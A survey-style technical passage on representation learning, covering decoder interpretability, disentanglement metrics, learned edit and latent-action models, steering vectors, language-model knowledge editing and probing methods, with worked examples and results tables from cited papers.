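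*Scalable Amortized GPLVMs for Single Cell Transcriptomics Data* (2024) points out that the decoder is not completely linear. A softmax function follows the matrix and turns its outputs into shares that add up to 1. Suppose three genes each have a share of one third, and a coordinate raises the output for gene A by 1 but has zero weight for the other two genes. Gene A's share rises to 0.58, and the other two fall to 0.21 each. A gene's predicted expression can therefore change even when its weight is zero. A normalisation step, which Svensson and colleagues found to improve the fit, makes the weights even harder to interpret.

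Readable weights also do not show that the coordinates are the true factors. Rotating the code and the matrix together gives new weights that are just as easy to read. The exact result for linear decoders with Gaussian noise does not directly apply to counts and a softmax, and the study had no list of true factors to compare with the code. The agreement with known genes is encouraging, but it covers only a few coordinates.

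Later work tries to keep the decoder readable without requiring it to be linear. *siVAE* learns a second code for the genes and combines it with the code for the cells in a nonlinear network. Lang and colleagues leave the decoder as it is. They start from the codes of actual inputs, change one coordinate at a time, and record how much each output changes. For small changes, this amounts to measuring the decoder's Jacobian. Because a nonlinear decoder's Jacobian varies with the code, a summary over many inputs can hide differences between them.

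### Separating the code from the final image

A model can also use a limited decoder to shape the code and a stronger network to produce the final image. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) gives an early argument for this design. Its model combines an autoregressive decoder with a variational autoencoder that produces its own reconstruction. The loss includes terms for the code and this reconstruction whether or not the autoregressive decoder uses them. Let Z stand for both, and C for their contribution to the loss. The lowest possible loss is then C + H(X|Z) if the autoregressive decoder uses Z, and C + H(X) if it does not. The first total is never larger, so using the code can reduce the loss even when the decoder is unlimited.

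In *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025) train the parts one after the other. They begin with a single variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder also take β as an input. Its objective weights reconstruction by 1 − β and the rate by β, with β between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary β of 1, and 0.8 to 4. At high values the code is noisy and the images are blurred, while at zero the code keeps almost everything.

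With the autoencoder fixed, a diffusion model then trains on its codes, learning to move a code at a high β in small steps towards the detailed code at β = 0, which the decoder turns into a sharp image. Because the autoencoder no longer changes, the diffusion model can be powerful without reducing the information in the original code. However, it cannot recover lost information. If the noisy code does not specify the shape of an earring, the diffusion model can only supply a plausible one.

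On photographs of celebrities, the model scored 0.378 on TAD, a disentanglement measure for attributes that are either present or absent. A β-VAE scored 0.088, and the best earlier method, DisDiff, scored 0.305. On FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, the model scored 17.9, the β-VAE 99.8 and DisDiff 18.3. On artificial data, the advantage in disentanglement disappears. The model's MIG on Shapes3D was 0.422, compared with 0.411 for FactorVAE, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. On Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, it scored slightly below FactorVAE. The clearest gain is therefore in producing sharp images from a code of about the same quality.

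The noise level in this model is the same in every coordinate, so, as in the linear case, the objective does not determine the rotation of the code. Any alignment must come from something else, such as the architecture or training algorithm.

### Language models as decoders

For text, the decoder is now often a large language model that can write fluent sentences without a code, so whether it uses the code depends partly on how the code enters the model. In each layer, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier word, and later words draw on them through attention. According to *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), the model is more likely to ignore a code that enters as one additional key and value, because attention can give it little weight. Adding the code to all the keys and values reduces this problem without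 extra parameters.

In *LangVAE and LangSpace*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a linear map to compute additional keys and values from the code. They kept the language model's own weights fixed, which cut the number of trainable parameters by more than 95% for decoders with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They combined three encoders with four decoders and trained each pair on about 12,500 short explanatory sentences, with a 128-coordinate code. The table gives the results for two of the encoders. BLEU measures how closely the reconstructed sentence matches the original, and z-diff is the disentanglement score of Higgins and colleagues.

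| Decoder | BERT encoder: BLEU | BERT encoder: z-diff | Flan-T5 encoder: BLEU | Flan-T5 encoder: z-diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The results show no clear trend with decoder size. With BERT as the encoder, Llama had the highest disentanglement score and GPT-2 the lowest, but with Flan-T5 as the encoder, Mistral had the highest. When Carvalho and colleagues also gave the encoder a label for each word's role, such as who acts and on what, the smallest pair, BERT and GPT-2, had the best reconstruction of all, with a BLEU of 0.84. They suggest that the small code and data set favoured the simpler model. The labels did not consistently improve disentanglement.

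The decoders differ in family and training data as well as in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The results include neither the final rate of each model nor the spread over random seeds. A higher score could reflect a better arrangement of the code, a different amount of information in it, or a lucky run. To isolate the effect of size, one would have to train decoders from a single family to the same rate, with several seeds each.

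## Does the form of an edit change which factors show?

In theory, the form of an edit does change which factors show. Because an editing function also receives the original object, the code only has to describe the change. If the function is too simple, the same change needs a different code for each object. A function that is too flexible can use the same code to make different changes in different objects, and a penalty on information does not prevent this. The experiments below support parts of this argument, but none tests it directly.

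### What the original supplies

Let x₋ be the original and x₊ the edited object. The encoder receives both, and training minimises

E[ −ln p(x₊|x₋,z) ] + β E[ KL( q(z|x₋,x₊) ‖ p(z) ) ].

The prior is the same for every object, so the rate splits into

rate = I(Z;X₋) + I(Z;X₊|X₋) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is the information the code carries about the original. The second is the information it adds about the edited object, given the original. Since the editing function already has the original, the first term raises the rate without giving the function new information. The penalty therefore favours codes that leave out information about the original, as long as the function can still produce the edited object.

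Suppose the white square can be at 1,024 positions and each edit moves it one pixel left, right, up or down with equal probability. If we ignore the edges of the frame, a code that gives the new position without using the old one needs ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, while a code for the move needs only ln 4, or 1.4 nats.

*Variational Inference for Learning Representations of Natural Language Edits* (Marrese-Taylor, Reid and Matsuo, 2021) presents an early model of this form. Its encoder reads both versions of a sentence, with a tag for each word marking whether the edit added, removed, replaced or kept it. The posterior is a diagonal Gaussian and the prior a standard Gaussian. The editing function is an LSTM that receives the code at every step and can attend to every word of the original.

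The table shows how closely the output matched the edited sentence (BLEU) and how well a classifier could predict a label from the code. The label was the edit's quality in the Wikipedia data and the writer's level in the learners' English data.

| Model | Wikipedia: BLEU | Wikipedia: accuracy | Learners' English: BLEU | Learners' English: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information penalty | 0.81 | 0.672 | 0.65 | 0.831 |
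| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.649 | 0.56 | 0.409 |
| Full model | 0.84 | 0.780 | 0.68 | 0.958 |

The penalty made the code worse on every measure. Marrese-Taylor and colleagues attribute this to instability in the encoder. Partial posterior collapse could produce the same results, and it is a particular risk here because an editing function that can copy most of a sentence from the original can work with little information from the code.

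The full model starts from an encoder first trained without the penalty. It also has to predict the changed words from the code alone. Without the penalty, this extra task raised the accuracies to 0.767 and 0.939, so it probably accounts for much of the gain. But the network that predicts the words does not receive the original text, so the code has to supply different words for a change from 10 to 20 than for one from 50 to 100, even though both edits double a number.

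### Doubling a price

In this example, three items cost 10, 20 and 50, and every edit doubles or halves a price with equal probability. The table gives the codes for three editing functions. The first adds the code to the price, the second multiplies the price by it, and the third can be any function of the item and the code.

| Edit | Additive | Multiplicative | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 becomes 20 | +10 | 2 | +1 |
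| 10 becomes 5 | −5 | ½ | −1 |
| 20 becomes 40 | +20 | 2 | −1 |
| 20 becomes 10 | −10 | ½ | +1 |
| 50 becomes 100 | +50 | 2 | +1 |
| 50 becomes 25 | −25 | ½ | −1 |

To double the price of the three items, the additive function needs three codes (10, 20 and 50), while the multiplicative function needs only one. The additive model has six different codes, so it has to transmit ln 6, or 1.79 nats, compared with ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the multiplicative model. The extra 1.10 nats identify the item, which the additive function already receives as input but cannot use to set the amount it adds.

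Whether addition or multiplication works better depends on the edit and on how the model represents the object. To add 5 to prices of 10, 20 and 50, an additive function needs one code, while a multiplicative function needs three (1.5, 1.25 and 1.1). If the embedding contains the logarithm of the price, an additive function can double every price with one code, ln 2.

In the last column, +1 doubles the first and third prices but halves the second. The editing function also takes the item as an input, so it makes no errors. The rate is the same as for a consistent code, because reversing the sign of μ leaves the KL divergence unchanged. But the code on its own carries only 0.06 nats about whether the price doubles or halves, compared with 0.69 nats for the multiplicative code. If there were a fourth item whose signs were also reversed, the code alone would carry no information about this.

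A diagonal posterior doesn't ensure that a coordinate means the same thing for every object. It penalizes most rotations of a code, but not reversing a coordinate or swapping two of them. An unrestricted editing function could therefore use the first coordinate to shift squares sideways and resize hearts, and the second to resize squares and shift hearts sideways. The network's bias toward simple functions makes such codes less likely, because the meaning of the code would have to change abruptly between two similar objects, which a network may be slow to learn.

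### Straight and curved paths through a generator

Image generators provide the closest comparison of a simple and a more flexible edit. In Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, the object is the code w from which a trained generator, StyleGAN 2, draws an image. The usual edit adds the same vector to every w, for example to make any face smile. The alternative moves w along a path whose direction depends on where it currently is:

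dw/dt = f(w) / ‖f(w)‖.

The simplest nonlinear version uses f(w) = Aw + b. If we don't divide f(w) by its length, this form covers both edits from the price example. With A = 0, it adds the same amount to every price, and with A = 1 and b = 0, it doubles every price after a time of ln 2. Dividing by the length makes all paths equally long for the same time, so the comparison concerns only their direction.

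Khrulkov and colleagues used the same loss to train two kinds of edit, constant shifts and nonlinear paths whose direction varies. A separate network estimated each image's attributes, and the loss rewarded a change in the chosen attribute and penalised changes in the others. They tested both kinds of edit on two artificial datasets with known factors, Isaac3D (nine factors) and computer-rendered images from MPI3D (seven). The nonlinear paths could change the chosen attribute for all samples while keeping the others reasonably stable. The constant shifts either failed in part of the code space or disturbed more of the other attributes.

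Twenty-one people compared edited versions of real photographs, and the table shows by how many percentage points they favoured the nonlinear edit. InterFaceGAN, an earlier linear method, finds a plane that separates codes with the attribute from codes without it, then edits an image by moving its code at right angles to that plane.

| Comparison | Faces: requested change | Faces: identity kept | Landscapes: requested change | Landscapes: identity kept |
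|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant direction, same loss | +10 | +5 | +48 | +31 |
| InterFaceGAN | +34 | +4 | +47 | −20 |

The negative value is misleading because InterFaceGAN often made no visible change to the landscapes and so preserved them well. The first row is the fairer test, and it shows a small advantage for the nonlinear method on faces and a large one on landscapes. In edits for lush vegetation, the linear method tended to make existing surfaces greener, while the nonlinear method added trees and grass. For local changes such as a smile, InterFaceGAN did about as well as the nonlinear method.

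So whether a constant shift is enough depends on the factor and on the generator's code space. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that earlier work focused on linear edits because it mostly used faces. However, their experiment can't show how an editing function shapes a code, because the generator's code was already fixed, the training used labelled attributes, and the loss did not penalise information.

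### Linear edits and the largest changes

A latent action model learns the editing function and the code for the change together. It takes two successive frames of an unlabelled video, encodes what changed, and predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Robotics researchers hope the code will correspond to the robot's action, because videos are plentiful but records of actions are scarce.

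Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, solved the linear case. Let o be the first frame and o + Δ the second. The encoder returns z = Co + D(o + Δ), and the editing function returns Ao + Bz. The prediction error is then

(A + BC + BD − I) o + (BD − I) Δ.

If the change is uncorrelated with the first frame, the best A makes the first bracket zero, whatever the other matrices are. Training then minimises E‖(BD − I)Δ‖². The rank of BD cannot exceed the number of coordinates in the code, so this is PCA applied to the changes instead of the images.

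The code therefore captures whatever changes most, regardless of the cause. In simulations with 128 measurements and eight-dimensional actions, independent noise half as strong as the actions' effect did little harm. When a second agent's effect had half the standard deviation of the actions' effect, the code captured it only after the actions. When the second agent's effect had twice the standard deviation, the code captured it first, and no choice of code size excluded it.

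The derivation also shows that the code may contain any amount of the first frame, because A can cancel anything that C adds. The model limits the number of coordinates, not the rate, so it doesn't penalize this unwanted content. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues proved that data augmentation removes the unwanted content. They add one random offset to both frames that the encoder receives, and another to the editing function's input and target. The best solution then has A = I and C = −D, so the code depends only on the difference between the frames. An information penalty would also discourage copying the first frame into the code, since doing so raises I(Z;X₋) without improving the prediction.

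With a rate penalty, a diagonal posterior and fixed noise in each output, the linear edit model becomes the linear β-VAE from the earlier section, with changes in place of images. This can alter which factors the code keeps. Suppose position has a variance of 100 across images and size a variance of 4, while the changes made by edits have a variance of 1 in position and 3 in size. Suppose also that these changes are independent of the original image and have orthogonal effects on it. At βσ² = 2, an ordinary code carries 1.96 nats about position and 0.35 about size. The edit code carries nothing about the change in position and 0.20 nats about the change in size.

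A linear editing function also accounts for whatever part of the change it can predict from the original. In the price example, doubling and halving give 1.25 times the old price on average, so the best linear function uses A = 1.25. The code then has to supply the remaining plus or minus 7.5, 15 or 37.5 for the three items, so doubling still needs three codes.

This becomes a problem when the original predicts the action. In simulations by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, the code contained less information about the action when the action depended more closely on the frame. They therefore recommend training on more random behaviour rather than only on expert demonstrations. In the extreme case, if a shop always doubles its low prices and halves its high ones, a flexible editing function needs no code at all, so the code would omit the most important change in the data.

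### Changes in the background

Real videos also contain changes that have nothing to do with the action, such as people walking past. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the linear model to include a background that can change between frames. They proved that if these changes affect every direction of the observation, no code that minimises the prediction error can be independent of the new background. Only the second frame shows that background, so the editing function can get information about it only through the code.

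They tested this on LAPA, an existing nonlinear model, using pairs of videos that show the same movement, one with the original robot and one with a simulated replacement of a different type. The encoder received the first frame with the original robot and the second frame with the replacement. The editing function then applied the resulting code to the original first frame. The robot in the output resembled the replacement. If the code had described only the movement, the output should have shown the original robot in its new position.

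Lee and colleagues measured the match in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher values mean a closer match. The match with the correct next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in ordinary reconstruction. The match with the replacement's frame was only 1.9 decibels below what the model achieved when both frames showed the replacement. The code evidently carried much of the new frame's appearance, and the editing function copied it.

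A stronger penalty on information would not necessarily solve this, because in the linear model it removes small changes first, so a small movement disappears before a large background change. Lee and colleagues instead analyse remedies that distinguish changes by their cause. One replaces pixels with features from a vision model that responds less to the background. Another makes the code also predict a quantity that hardly depends on the background, such as the action or the optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel). In earlier simulations by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, action labels for 1% of the data were enough for learning to succeed despite strong disturbances.

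Another remedy is to take the code from a movement in front of one background and require it to produce the same movement in front of another. In the linear case, with suitably rescaled changes, this amounts to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions that two sets of measurements share. It would also rule out the reversed signs in the price example, because if +1 doubles one price and halves another, transferring the code between the items gives the wrong result. But the method needs pairs of objects that are known to undergo the same change, which is a form of supervision.

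To test these ideas with nonlinear networks, Lee and colleagues used a small grid in which a square moved through the top three rows while the pixels in the bottom row changed at random. The standard model encoded more of the random row when its pixels were brighter. In models with either the transfer task or action labels, the codes were nearly independent of that row.

### Separating the layout from the appearance

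Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *DiLA*, limit what the editing function can work on. Their model splits each frame into a structure code for the spatial layout and a content code for appearance. The latent action only has to predict the next structure code:

next structure = current structure + F(current structure, z).

The formula adds a displacement, but the network F can compute a different displacement for each layout, so the same action code can have different effects. The action encoder is more limited because it receives only the differences between successive structure codes, which makes it harder to give the same change different codes in different objects.

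When the researchers removed the action code and its editing function, and passed the next structure code straight to the decoder, texture leaked into the structure code. When they then combined the layout of one video with the appearance of another, the result mixed both appearances. This supports the idea that predicting changes through a narrow code helps separate layout from appearance. But the evidence consists of example images, and the separation is between two large blocks, not individual factors.

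*DiLA* also compares different bottlenecks for the action code. Its own limits the size of the codes, encourages them to vary, and requires a movement and its reverse to have opposite codes. The others use either eight discrete symbols per position or a Gaussian code with a rate penalty at β = 0.0001. The table gives prediction errors for generated video (LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference) and the range of errors across four new datasets when a linear function predicted the true robot actions. "After transfer" means that the researchers applied one video's action codes to a second video, encoded the result, and used the new codes on the first video.

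| Bottleneck | Video error | Video error after transfer | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLA's own | 0.263 | 0.343 | 0.009–0.119 |
| Discrete | 0.334 | 0.442 | 0.023–0.160 |
| Gaussian with rate penalty | 0.346 | 0.434 | 0.041–0.190 |

The Gaussian code gave the worst action predictions on all four datasets. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues conclude that such priors can be too restrictive and distort the natural shape of the action space. But transfer increased the Gaussian model's video error by 0.088, close to DiLA's 0.080. The Gaussian codes therefore kept their meaning across videos about as well as DiLA's, even though the model's predictions were already worse before transfer. The comparison also includes only one value of β, which is not enough to judge information penalties in general.

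### Adding vectors when few concepts change

Researchers often make additive edits to language models, adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal embedding to change one property of the text. The same vector works for every text only if the embedding represents the property linearly, just as doubling any price adds the same amount to its logarithm. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) assume this linearity and ask when the right vectors can be found without labels.

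Their model takes the difference between the embeddings of two texts, encodes it with a linear map, and reconstructs it with another. They proved that reconstruction alone identifies the changing concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture. If the model also has to use as few non-zero coordinates as possible, it recovers each concept separately, up to order and scale. The proof requires that the concepts change in sufficiently varied combinations. For instance, two concepts that always change together can't be separated from the data.

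Sparsity can determine which axes a code uses. Suppose pairs of texts differ in either language or grammatical gender, but never both. A code with a separate coordinate for each factor represents each change with one number, while the same code rotated by 45 degrees needs two. A linear β-VAE responds only to the covariance of the differences, so it would score both codes equally if the two changes were equally large. The sparsity penalty is lower for the unrotated code, but it limits how many concepts change, not how much information the code carries.

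Joshi and colleagues tested the method on embeddings from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the mean correlation between learned coordinates and labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect. GemmaScope is a set of sparse autoencoders that other researchers trained on the embeddings themselves. The linear probe uses the labels.

| Data | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
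| Language only | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Biographies, with gender and profession | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 |

The gain is clearest for correlated concepts. Two concepts may usually occur together and still change one at a time, so changes can distinguish them more clearly than the embeddings alone. On the more realistic datasets the advantage is often small, and for the biographies the standard deviation was 0.206. Joshi and colleagues also found that steering was more accurate when the code had more coordinates than there were changing concepts, even though its correlation with the concepts fell substantially. A code can therefore be useful for editing without giving each concept a single coordinate.

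To edit images, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (*SAEdit*, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the text embeddings that control an image generator. Its code has 65,536 coordinates, of which about 300 are active for each token. To find an edit such as "laughing", they compared about 100 pairs of prompts with and without that word and kept the coordinates that changed most. They then added the resulting direction to the sparse code of one token, such as "woman", and decoded the result.

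If the autoencoder has the usual linear decoder, adding a direction to the sparse code still amounts to adding a fixed vector to the text embedding, apart from reconstruction error. The edit therefore has the same form as one that uses a direction taken straight from the embeddings, and the sparse code helps choose a better vector. In example images, the direct method often changed too little or altered other parts of the scene, while the sparse directions were more precise. In 390 pairwise comparisons, users preferred *SAEdit* overall to four other editing methods, with win rates from 70% to 93%.

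The generator still limits what an additive edit can separate. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green gave it an unnatural, cartoon-like texture. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the sparse autoencoder can't fully separate concepts that the generator entangles.

### Edits to a language model's knowledge

An edit can also change a neural network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, trained an editor called IBKE to correct individual facts in a language model. A good edit should carry over to related questions and leave unrelated answers unchanged. IBKE compresses the gradient for the new fact (the direction the model's weights would have to move) into a short code, with a penalty on the information the code carries. The editing function then uses this code to adjust the gradient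 and the strength of each token's contribution before updating the weights.

In two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the codes, edits of the same relation, such as "has part", formed clusters. The clusters also appeared without the information penalty, so they don't depend on the bottleneck, although the penalty gave them clearer boundaries and fewer outliers. The plots do not show whether a relation has its own coordinate, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but not axes.

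The effect on the edits themselves is more informative. With multi-vector codes, success on the edited facts and preservation of unrelated answers were usually best at β = 0.1, while transfer to related questions was best at β = 1. All three got worse at β = 10, where the codes became too similar. With single-vector codes, any increase in β made the results worse. In another test, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained editors on facts from one field and tried them on others. For the editor trained on literature, the penalty improved transfer to related questions by more than 3.5 percentage points in nearly all 25 fields. This is good evidence that a moderate penalty can remove details specific to one edit, at least with this editing function.

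### Changing only the editing function

Of these studies, only the one on IBKE changes part of the editing function while keeping the information penalty. Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the component that sets the strength of each token's contribution. Success on the edited facts fell only slightly, but transfer to related questions and the preservation of unrelated answers got worse. Because this comparison measures only the edited model's answers, it does not show whether the form of the edit changes which factors appear in the code. A direct test would train the same encoder on the same pairs with each of three editing functions (an additive function, a function that can scale and shift, and a deep network) and adjust β so that all three codes have the same rate. The argument from the price example predicts that where the same change affects objects differently, the additive model's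 code will reveal more about the original. The deep network's code should reveal less, but may produce the wrong change when applied to another object. A disentanglement score alone could miss this difference, so the test would also have to measure how much each code reveals about the original and whether it produces the right change in other objects.

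## When a complex probe finds a factor, is the factor in the code?

Yes, in the sense that the code contains information about the factor, as long as the probe also succeeds on data outside its training set. But a simpler function may be unable to use that information, and the network that produced the code may never use it.

For example, let a and b be independent fair coin flips. One coordinate of a code stores a, and the other stores the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise.

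| a | b | z₁ = a | z₂ = a xor b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bit b is 1 exactly when z₁ and z₂ differ. It is uncorrelated with each coordinate, so the best linear probe gives it a probability of one half for every code, which is no better than chance. (A linear rule that had to answer yes or no could still get three of the four codes right.) A network with two hidden units computes b without error:

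b = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) − 2 ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1).

The code contains ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information about b, whichever probe we use. The gap that MIG measures for b would be zero, because neither coordinate alone carries any information about b.

### Information that a class of probes can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class V of allowed probes. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average loss, −ln f(Y|Z), that any probe f in V can reach when it predicts Y from the code Z. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss of a probe in V that ignores the code. The usable information is the difference:

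I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

In the example, the usable information about b is 0 for linear probes, 0.22 nats for networks with one hidden unit, and 0.69 nats for networks with two. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear functions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to the variance that linear regression explains.

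Processing a code can't increase its mutual information with a factor, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Similarly, replacing z₂ with the exclusive-or of z₁ and z₂ raises the usable information about b for linear probes from 0 to 0.69 nats. An encoder can therefore help even though the raw pixels already contain every factor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for trained networks, whose codes can contain a lot of information in a form too nonlinear for a given class of probes to use.

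Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error by a term that shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of V, so the estimate is most reliable for simple probes.

### Charging for what a classifier can read

The exact information bottleneck depends only on mutual information, so it rates a code that stores a and b separately no higher than the code with the exclusive-or. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, replace both terms of the objective with usable information. For a target Y, their encoder minimises

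−I_V(Z → Y) + β I_V(Z → other labels).

Computing the penalty involves taking all inputs with the same value of Y, assigning them arbitrary new labels, and measuring how well classifiers in V can predict these labels from the code. In practice, three or four extra classifiers learn to predict random labels while the encoder learns to make those classifiers fail.

Suppose the target is a, and b is irrelevant. The second coordinate equals b when a = 0 and 1 − b when a = 1. A linear classifier can therefore recover b among inputs with the same value of a, but no single linear classifier can recover it across all inputs. Because the penalty is computed separately for each value of the target, it detects b even when V contains only linear classifiers.

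Dubois and colleagues proved that if the target is a function of the input, and the code makes the target fully readable but nothing else, then every classifier in V that fits the training data also does as well as possible on new data. They tested this by searching for classifiers that fit the training images but did badly on new ones. The worst such classifier had a loss of 10.23 without a penalty, 1.82 with the ordinary variational bottleneck and 1.41 with the decodable bottleneck. The decodable bottleneck's loss rose to 1.54 when its penalty used a simpler class of classifiers than the one later applied to the code, and to 1.94 when it used a more complex class.

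In another test, each photograph had a handwritten digit drawn over it as a distraction. Raising β made the digit harder to read from the code. This is good evidence that one can choose what to remove from the code by choosing a class of classifiers. However, the method needs labels, and the experiments did not test whether each factor had its own coordinate.

### Plotting error against capacity

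A single probe tests only one class of functions. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) instead train probes of increasing capacity for each factor and plot their test error against capacity. Capacity can be, for example, the depth of a decision tree or the number of extra parameters in a neural network. If a factor is easy to read, the error is low from the start. If the factor is present but hard to decode, the error starts high and falls as capacity increases. If noise has removed part of the factor, the error levels off above zero.

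They summarise the curve in a score called explicitness:

E = 1 − A / ( ½ (κ_max − κ_min)(L_base − L_best) ).

Here A is the area between the curve and the lowest loss the code allows, κ is the capacity, L_base is the loss of a baseline that ignores the code, and L_best is the best possible loss. A score of 1 means the simplest probe does as well as any other. A score of 0 occurs, for instance, when the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best value as capacity increases.

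For bit b in the example, the loss is 0.69 nats with a linear probe, 0.48 with one hidden unit and 0 with two. E is −0.19 if the largest probe in the series has two hidden units and 0.70 if it has eight, although the code and the losses are the same. The full curve of loss against probe size is therefore more informative than E.

The table gives results for MPI3D photographs, with neural networks as probes. Here, disentanglement measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, and informativeness is 1 minus the lowest prediction error.

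| Code | Disentanglement | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors with added noise | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Linear mixture of the true factors | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The β-VAE separated the factors much better than the ordinary VAE but made them hardly any easier to read. A factor can also be easy to read from a code that separates the factors poorly. A linear probe can recover 93% of the variance in horizontal position from the twisted Gaussian code discussed earlier, which had a SAP score of 0.09.

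Raw pixels score higher than either model largely because a linear probe has more weights when its input is larger. For plain autoencoders, explicitness rose from 0.74 with 5 coordinates to 0.93 with 500, so a fair comparison needs codes of the same size. The type of probe also affects the score. The linear mixture scored 1.00 with neural network probes but 0.72 with random forests, whose decision trees split on one coordinate at a time.

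Across 30 learned codes, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on 14 further tasks. But half of these tasks involved predicting a weighted sum of the factors, and the other half involved telling whether one factor was above its median. The probes were linear, so a code whose factors linear probes could read was bound to do well. The correlation is therefore little evidence of how codes would perform on tasks that combine the factors in more complicated ways.

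### How much does the probe learn by itself?

A large probe can memorise answers instead of finding a general rule. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the tags. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

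| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better at grammar than the linear probe but far better at memorising. Reducing it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to regularise probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

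Accuracy on the control task also depends on the vectors, however. To memorise a tag for each word, the probe must first identify the word from its vector, and some vectors make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is why ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 compared with 31.4). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on such a task and would therefore count as unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language, because it gives a word such as "love" the same tag everywhere, whereas in real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb.

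Low selectivity is a reason to doubt that the probe found a general rule, but it does not show that the information is absent. The code with the exclusive-or has only four different values, and a network with two hidden units can learn any labelling of them. The network's selectivity for b is therefore zero, even though the code determines b completely.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the control task by measuring how briefly the labels can be described using the code, counting the probe's complexity as part of the description. Other papers design control tasks around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe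 could score well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Position alone can't explain the probes' scores, because all 50 probes in the main results did better than this control. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### The Othello board

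In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They then trained probes to predict from the model's hidden state whether each square was empty, black or white.

Linear probes were wrong for at least 20.4% of the squares, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong for only 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear probes were wrong for at least 25.4%, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probes alone. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

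In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move. The table gives each probe's best accuracy across the network's layers.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
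| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

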